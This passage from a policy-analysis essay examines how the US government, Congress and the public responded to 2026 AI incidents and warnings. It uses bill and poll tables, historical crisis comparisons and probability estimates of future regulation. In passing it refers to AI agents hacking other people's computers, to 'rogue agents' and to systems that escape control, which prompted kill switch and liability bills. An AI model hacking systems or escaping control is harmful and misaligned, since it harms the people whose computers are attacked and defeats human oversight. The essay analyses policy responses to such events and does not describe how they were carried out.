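Trump's language about safety softened when he talked to China. In September the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

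The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. Without a text, neither country can show that the other has broken the agreement, and a later president has no written terms to carry out.

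The incident channel is the more promising part. It loosely resembles the duty to warn other countries that governments agreed on after Chernobyl, and like that duty it would cost companies very little. The 1986 convention, however, specified when a government had to give notice and what it had to disclose.

The meeting also weakens one of Trump's arguments. In September he wrote that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way, which was a reason for the United States not to regulate either. It's too early to know whether Xi really wants joint limits, but if he does, American restrictions would not necessarily give China an advantage.

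### Where the responses stood in December

| Response | Date | How far it had got by early December 2026 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| House kill switch bill (Lieu, Moran) | 23 July | Introduced | Bill |
| AI testing bill (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Introduced 2025, revived 15 September | No vote | Bill |
| Senate kill switch bill (Kennedy) | Planned for 16 September | No vote | Bill |
| Frontier Act (Trahan, Obernolte) | Promoted in September | No vote | Bill |
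| Superintelligence ban (Sanders, Casar) | 23 September | Unveiled | Bill |
| White House accord | 29 September | Signed, unenforceable | Statement |
| Senate hearing | 30 September | Held | Inquiry |
| Liability bill (Hawley, Murphy) | By 1 October | Introduced | Bill |
| FTC investigation | Began in summer | Subpoenas and demands for testimony | Inquiry |
| US–China "joint guardrails" | November | Announced without a text | Statement |

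None of the bills had become law. The FTC investigation is the hardest item to classify because the agency was using existing powers. It counts as an inquiry for now because the FTC had not ordered any company to change a product or pay a penalty. Such an order would move it to the third level. The only clear federal action at that level in 2026 was the June export controls, which came before the hack.

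Every bill in the table expires when the current Congress ends in early January, so sponsors who want to continue will have to reintroduce their bills in the next Congress, which will be friendlier. According to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), Democrats are set to control both chambers, which could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Many Democrats had already told reporters in September that they would take up AI in 2027. Lieu had been privately pressing House Democratic leaders to create a select committee on AI, and most of Solender's sources thought the idea had a decent chance.

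Smith notes that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, so voters seem to have changed Congress mostly for reasons other than the AI alarms. This opening is limited because Trump remains president, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto.

### What the polls recorded

If the alarms changed public opinion, polls taken in September should differ from those taken before July, but few pollsters asked the same question both times.

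| Question | Before the alarms | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 | 53% |
| AI is moving or developing too quickly | 60% (Fox News, reported in February 2026) | 64% (AP-NORC) |
| Concerned that AI could end humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42% in 2023 | 61% |
| Concerned that AI could end humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 45% in 2023 | 44% |

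The Quinnipiac figures are the best comparison. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) recorded an 11-point rise in the year before the alarms. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found almost no further change after a summer of hacks and a month of extinction warnings. But the question was about people's daily lives, which an attack on Hugging Face did not affect, so people could have become more worried about disasters without changing their answer.

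There is some evidence that the alarms raised public concern about AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported rising concern in a poll taken from 18 to 21 September. The longer comparison in YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* covers three years in which AI changed enormously, so the alarms may account for only a small part of the increase among liberals. The four-point gap between the two surveys about speed means very little because they used different questions. Bevan (2026), in *To AI or Not To AI?*, describes a Fox News poll of voters on the use of AI, while Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a survey of all adults about its development.

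Most Americans already wanted more AI regulation before anything went wrong at Hugging Face. In a survey from February and March 2026, Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% of Americans, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 74% thought the government was not doing enough, as RetailWire's *Majority of Americans Believe Businesses, Gov’t Aren’t Doing Enough on AI Standards* reported. By late September, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Congress's inaction was therefore not due to a lack of public support, and more support would probably not have been enough to change it.

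The public also wanted fairly moderate measures. Quinnipiac found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them only to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans preferred slowing AI to stopping it. More people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%), even after months of news about rogue agents. A politician could respond with tougher penalties for criminals, without regulating the companies' models.

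Neither party had much to gain from the issue. Labow reports that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Only 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI, but this is a minor problem for a president if people vote on other issues.

Views of AI were also becoming more partisan. In the September YouGov poll, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. Conservatives had been slightly more worried than liberals about human extinction in 2023, but by 2026 they were 17 points less worried. Still, 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too quickly, but a Republican legislator who agreed would have had to oppose the president, and few did.

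### Did the hacks or the warnings matter more?

The insiders' warnings mattered more than the hack, judged by how many members of Congress spoke up. The hack led to a few statements and a bill with two sponsors. Coxon's post reported no new incident, but it prompted dozens of members to call for action within three days. This is surprising given the research on focusing events, because the insiders had only said what they believed.

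Several things may explain it. Legislators learned from the warnings what the hack might mean, much as viewers in 1991 learned from reporters in northern Iraq whom to blame for what they were seeing. Coxon had given up money to speak, which made him harder to dismiss. The timing also helped, because the hack became public shortly before Congress's usual August break, while the warnings came when members were in Washington and eight weeks from an election.

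The warnings might also have achieved much less without the hack. In their letter of 15 September, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that recent hacking by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage these systems could do, and they did not cite Coxon's prediction as evidence. A legislator who would have dismissed a prediction of extinction in June had a concrete reason to take it more seriously in September. The order of events makes it impossible to separate the effect of the warnings from that of the hack.

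The separate effects of the incidents and the warnings are easier to see in the bills. The kill switch and liability bills deal with systems that escape control or hack other people's computers, and each had a Republican and a Democratic sponsor. Sanders's ban deals with the extinction risk that Coxon warned about, and its two known backers were both on the left. So the incidents produced narrower proposals with a wider range of supporters. The warnings attracted more attention, but the incidents may have been more useful for getting a law through a divided Senate, where most bills need 60 votes.

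The warnings also provoked President Trump, whose posts of 14 September answered Amodei and others demanding restrictions. He had long opposed AI legislation, but after calling the danger a hoax he would have found it embarrassing to sign a safety bill two weeks later.

### Was policy uncertain?

The US government showed some policy uncertainty, in Robinson's sense, in the early summer of 2026. It quickly reversed its export controls on Anthropic, which looks more like improvisation than a plan. The FTC also opened its investigation that summer.

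The administration, however, clearly opposed new restrictions. Trump's June order had already stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. By mid-September he and Johnson were publicly resisting new rules, and the vice president defended the same approach two weeks later. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump's opposition as the background to Congress's failure to agree. The FTC's subpoenas were consistent with this position, since Trump held that existing powers were enough and the FTC was using one.

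Robinson's other condition, critical and empathetic framing, was only partly met. News reports in September criticised Congress for doing nothing, but there were no victims for viewers to sympathise with. His model therefore predicts that the government would keep its policy and use its press operation to defend it. This is roughly what happened, including a ceremony at the White House. The prediction is more convincing than most made for older crises, because anyone could have made it from Trump's posts on 14 September, before the Senate talks stalled.

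But the model may have given the right result for the wrong reason. It mainly describes the executive, and these bills were in Congress, where the House was about to leave for six weeks. Republicans controlled both chambers, and many of them worried about China regardless of the president's view. The bills might have failed even if Trump had been undecided. American state legislatures also introduce many more gun bills after mass shootings without reliably tightening the law, and few people would attribute that to a governor's certainty.

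Five months is also a short time in which to judge a legislature. California passed its companion chatbot law almost a year after the lawsuit that prompted it, even though its governor had not called the problem a hoax. A federal AI law in 2027 would still be a fairly quick response to the July hack.

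## What the cases share, and an estimate for AI

Vivid failures have led to responses ranging from a non-binding declaration to a national nuclear phase-out. The table below compares the cases using the five levels of response. For the foreign crises, the third level covers anything a government could order without a new law, from a hospital flight to the deployment of 28,000 troops. Coverage is labeled "sympathetic" if it sided with the victims without clearly attacking the government.

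| Case | Policy uncertain? | Coverage critical? | Cause clear? | Cheap instrument ready? | Main opponents | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia, 1984 (Britain) | No | Sympathetic | Yes | Yes | Ministers, on long-term help | Level 3, mostly existing money |
| Northern Iraq, 1991 | No, at first | Yes | Yes | Yes | Diplomats | Level 3: safe havens |
| Somalia, 1992 | Yes | Little coverage beforehand | Yes | No | Some military officers | Level 3: troops |
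| Somalia, 1993 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Few | Level 3: withdrawal |
| Irma, 1993 | No | Sympathetic | Yes | Yes | Few | Level 3: small airlift |
| Sarajevo, 1994 | Yes | Sympathetic | No, but assumed | Yes | Few by then | Level 3: ultimatum |
| Rwanda, 1994 | No | No | Misreported | No | US administration | Relief after the genocide |
| Gorazde, 1995 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Officials wary of escalation | Level 3: air strike threat |
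| Kosovo, 1999 (ground troops) | No | Yes, in newspapers | Yes | No | US administration | No change |
| Syria, 2013 (Britain) | No, leaders wanted to act | Sympathetic | Yes | Yes | Parliament | Aid, no strikes |
| Alan Kurdi, 2015 (Canada) | No, until an election | Yes | Yes | Yes | Outgoing government | Level 3: resettlement |
| Borderline natural disasters | Rarely | Not needed | Yes | Yes | Nobody | Level 3: small relief |
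| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, licences | Deadlock in Congress | Level 3: costly rules |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, guidelines | Few | Level 4: narrow treaties |
| Fukushima, 2011 (treaty) | No | Yes | Yes | No | US and Russia | Level 1: declaration |
| Fukushima, 2011 (Germany) | No | Yes | Yes | Ready but costly | Government, briefly | Level 5: phase-out |
| US mass shootings | No | Yes | Yes, but not the remedy | Yes, on both sides | Gun-rights groups | Level 2, some looser laws |
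| COVID-19 and risky virus research | Not before 2025 | Yes | No | Yes, grant conditions | Some scientists | Level 3, after five years |
| Cruise, 2023 | Partly | Yes, partly mistaken | Yes | Yes, permit | Cruise | Level 3 |
| Waymo, 2026 | Partly | Some | Yes | Yes, permit | Few | Level 3 |
| Westfield deepfakes, 2023 | Yes | Yes | AI yes, maker no | Partly | Few | Level 4 |
| Grok, 2026 (EU) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, list of bans | Few | Level 4 |
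| Chatbot deaths (California) | Yes | Yes | Disputed in court | No | Governor, on the stricter bill | Level 4 |
| AI alarms of 2026 (federal) | No | Partly | Mostly | Only in part | President, House Speaker | Levels 1 and 2 |

### Which conditions mattered

Governments nearly always acted at the third level or above when they had an easy-to-use policy tool ready and nobody was willing and able to block it. When an opponent could block action, as in Britain in 2013 or in the Fukushima treaty talks, even enormous coverage had little effect. When governments had no easy-to-use tool, they mostly did nothing or took a long time to act.

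This reasoning risks being circular, because whenever a government acted quickly, a researcher can find an instrument that must have been ready. But several of these instruments were documented beforehand. NATO had its Bosnian air plan before the market shelling, and California had the power to suspend Cruise's permit before the accident.

Policy uncertainty also helps to explain the results, though less reliably. It fits the difference between Gorazde and Kosovo. But Britain reversed a fairly settled position on the Kurds, Germany reversed one on nuclear power, and Canadian voters replaced a government that would not change its policy. A settled policy is unlikely to change until the people in charge or their interests change.

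Neither critical coverage nor a clear cause separates the cases where policy changed from those where it didn't. Newspapers attacked Western policy over both Srebrenica and Kosovo, while small disasters got relief without any criticism. The cause of the expulsions from Kosovo was clear, but the US government also restricted risky virus research while scientists still disagreed about where COVID-19 came from. A clear cause probably matters more for treaties and lawsuits, where somebody has to accept blame or pay.

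With 24 rows and five conditions, these are only patterns. Most of the entries are judgements, and famous cases are overrepresented compared with the many failures that changed nothing. The disaster study also found that news matters most in borderline decisions, which are the ones scholars like to study.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

A prime minister or president could order most of the foreign interventions alone. But a federal restriction on AI companies usually needs 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, so opponents can block it at either step.

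Opponents of AI safety laws are also richer than those in the other cases, and the Somali famine had no lobby defending it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, point to reporting that AI campaign spending in the 2028 election will far exceed what the industry and its critics spent in the 2026 midterms. Companies can also offer voluntary measures in place of a law. The White House accord of September 2026 had no dates, but in early December its six signatories agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, noted that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. These promises are better than the original ones, but they also give legislators who would prefer not to vote a reason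 to wait until February.

Another difference is that the harm people fear most from AI hasn't happened yet. Film of a famine shows the suffering that relief would reduce, but a near miss shows only a small harm, and someone has to argue that it implies a large one. Existing reporting rules also often depend on harm that has already occurred. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage.

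They ran ten AI incidents through their own eight-part test for deciding which ones deserve an international response. The test worked well for sudden, severe events with an identifiable chain of causes, but poorly for harms that build up gradually. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. This harm didn't happen on a particular day, and nobody can say for any single conversation whether the person would have been unwell without it. A harm like this could be far worse than the July hack and still never become a focusing event.

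A frightening AI failure can also persuade a government to build faster, a response with no equivalent in famine relief. Kidd (2022), in *How will the world respond to "AI x-risk warning shots"*, asked whether COVID-19 and Hiroshima are fair precedents, and whether a shock like Hiroshima leads to strategic deterrence. The deterrence question is a good one because the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after Hiroshima showed the world what nuclear war would mean.

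Other differences make a response to AI more likely. Regulating a company puts no soldiers at risk, and fear of losing soldiers was the main reason Western governments stayed out of Bosnia and Rwanda. The victims of an AI failure may also be voters' own children. Courts and permit agencies offer a quick way to act that barely existed in the foreign crises. Policy can also change before any public failure. In June 2026, weeks before the July hack became public, President Trump asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess advanced models before release. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes this as a drastic change.

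On balance, I think these differences make modest responses more likely, and costly ones less likely, than in the foreign crises. A single probability that "the government will act" would hide this.

### A probability for each level

The ranges below are the author's judgement of the chance of at least one response at each level within twelve months. They assume an incident that leads the American news for several days and in which people were hurt or easily could have been.

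| Response | Federal government | Any US government, federal or state |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Statements | Over 97% | Over 99% |
| 2. Bills or inquiries | 90–97% | 95–99% |
| 3. Binding action under existing powers | 20–40% | 45–70% |
| 4. A narrow new law | 10–20% | 30–50% |
| 5. A costly general restriction | 2–8% | 3–10% |

Statements and bills are close to certain because they cost so little. Even the July hack, which hurt nobody, produced both.

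The chance of the third level, a binding order, depends heavily on what fails. It is well above the top of the range for a driverless car in California and much lower for a general-purpose model, which needs no permit. The federal government showed it can improvise when it used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026, but the Federal Trade Commission had only asked questions by December.

The estimate for a narrow law is much higher because the states can pass one too. There are fifty legislatures, and California took just under twelve months to pass its companion chatbot law. At the federal level, the most likely laws are a duty to report incidents or something like the House kill switch bill. Trump opposes new rules, but he might well sign a narrow bill that he could present as protecting children or punishing criminals.

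These figures are the chances that a response will follow an incident, but some responses would have come anyway. The effect of an incident is therefore smaller, especially for bills, which members of Congress now introduce constantly.

### What forecasters have said

The closest published comparison comes from a 2023 workshop held by the forecasting company Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports a median forecast of 30% that by 2025 the United States would restrict the computing power used to train AI if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first, and 10% otherwise. Participants repeatedly reasoned that a warning shot could win support for proposals that had been politically impossible.

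I would not put much weight on the 30%, because only five or six people answered each question on average and the threshold for a moderate catastrophe was very low. A disaster qualified if it led one senior official from any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern in public, and participants put the chance of that happening by 2030 at 80%. The threefold ratio is more useful than the levels. If a costly restriction has a 1% to 3% chance of passing in an ordinary year, tripling it gives 3% to 9%, which is close to the range in the table.

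Participants in the same workshop estimated a 15% chance that the government would require reports on large training runs by 2026. President Biden imposed that requirement in October 2023 under the Defense Production Act, though no catastrophe had prompted it, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. People who think about AI policy mainly as legislation may underrate what a president can do with existing powers, and how easily the next president can undo it.

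A more recent survey supports the same conclusion. In May and June 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked AI experts and people with strong forecasting records when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the experts' median forecast as a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. If "by 2028" means the end of that year, the first figure is equivalent to about 11% a year. Two days after the survey closed, the US government issued its export controls on Anthropic's models. These came close to counting as such a restriction, but did not because the models had already been released. Forecasters who expected a later date argued that voluntary restraint by companies would replace government action, which fairly describes the auditor pledges that came in December.

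The LEAP question covers three jurisdictions. Restricting one model would be enough for a yes, even without an incident, so the question mostly measures the third level of response.

Two prediction markets covered federal law directly. BetaPoly's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, which copies prices from the Polymarket exchange, showed 27% in May 2026. ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?* showed 17% on the Kalshi exchange on 3 June. The two markets used different definitions, and both were thinly traded, with total trading of about $98,000 on the first and $7,100 on the second. Both prices came before the July hack. They look too high in hindsight, but a single outcome is weak evidence of that, since an event with a 17% chance usually doesn't happen.

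RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* shows a consensus forecast of 1% that Congress would enact substantive AI regulation before 2026. The figure dates from early December 2025, with 26 days left, so it mainly reflects that nothing had passed yet and has limited use as a baseline.

Another market, *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?*, was about companies. To resolve yes, it required a single event to make more than two AI developers turn sharply towards alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Promising to hire an auditor falls well short of such a turn. In December 2025, traders put the probability of a yes at 18%.

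### A worked example for a costly general restriction

Suppose five things have to happen before an incident leads to a policy like mandatory licensing of advanced models. The numbers are assumptions, chosen to show how the calculation works.

| Step | Assumed chance | Why it might be about right |
|---|---|---|
| People notice the incident | 0.9 | Sudden events rarely stay hidden, though gradual harms do |
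| They blame AI | 0.7 | Investigators may blame a user, a hostile state or ordinary software |
| The government is undecided | 0.4 | Presidents and majorities change, but this one opposes new rules |
| A proposal is ready | 0.6 | Somebody has to have drafted workable text |
| The government enacts it | 0.3 | Industry resists and most bills die |

Multiplying the five factors gives 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 ≈ 0.045, or about 5%. The first two steps resemble conditions in the LessWrong framework for effective warning shots. Even if everybody noticed the incident and blamed AI, the result would rise only to about 7%. Doubling the third factor to 0.8 raises the result to about 9%. Halving it to 0.2, which may be more accurate while Trump is president, gives about 2%.

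The fourth factor has probably risen since the summer. By December 2026 Congress had three serious bills on advanced AI, and Hashim and colleagues report that all of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft and is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. Raising the fourth factor to 0.9 and leaving the others unchanged brings the estimate to about 7%.

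If the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately.

### Why the steps are not independent

Multiplying the numbers is correct only if each one is the chance of that step *given that the earlier steps have happened*. People making such estimates tend to judge each step separately, which makes the result too low because a severe incident makes several steps more likely at once.

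Suppose half of all incidents are severe and half are mild. After a severe one, the government is undecided 60% of the time and enacts a ready proposal 50% of the time. After a mild one, the figures are 20% and 10%. The averages are still 40% and 30%, which multiply to 12%. But the two steps happen together in 30% of severe cases and 2% of mild ones, an average of 16%. Using 16% instead of 12% raises the final estimate from 4.5% to 6%.

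The method also assumes that every step is necessary, but some can be skipped. A government that already wants a restriction, for example, does not have to be undecided first. Each alternative route adds a little to the total.

Some links between the factors would instead make the simple product too high. A rogue agent caught during a company's own test is easy to blame on AI but may do almost no damage. An engineered pandemic could kill millions and never be traced to a chatbot. A ready proposal also gives opponents something to organise against. I think severity matters more than these effects, so the simple product is probably somewhat too low for a single incident.

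For several incidents, assuming independence has the opposite effect and makes the estimate too high. If five incidents each had an independent 4.5% chance of leading to a costly restriction, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.955⁵, or about 21%. (Rounding to 5% first gives 23%.) But five incidents in two years would happen under the same president and much the same Congress. If the government stays either undecided or opposed for the whole period, the chance falls to about 18%. If the availability of a proposal and the votes to pass it are also fixed for the whole period, it falls to about 7%, not much higher than for one incident. Once people have noticed one failure and blamed AI for it, four more add little to the chance of a restriction unless the politics changes.

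The public may get used to incidents, as a White House spokesman thought had happened with pictures from Sarajevo by 1995. But an early failure can also leave behind institutions or legal powers that help with the response to the next one. After Chernobyl, the world's nuclear operators copied the inspection institute that American power companies had founded after Three Mile Island. California restricted Waymo using powers it had created after the trouble with Cruise. Even an AI incident that produces only a reporting duty or a well-drafted bill could make a stronger response to a later incident more likely.
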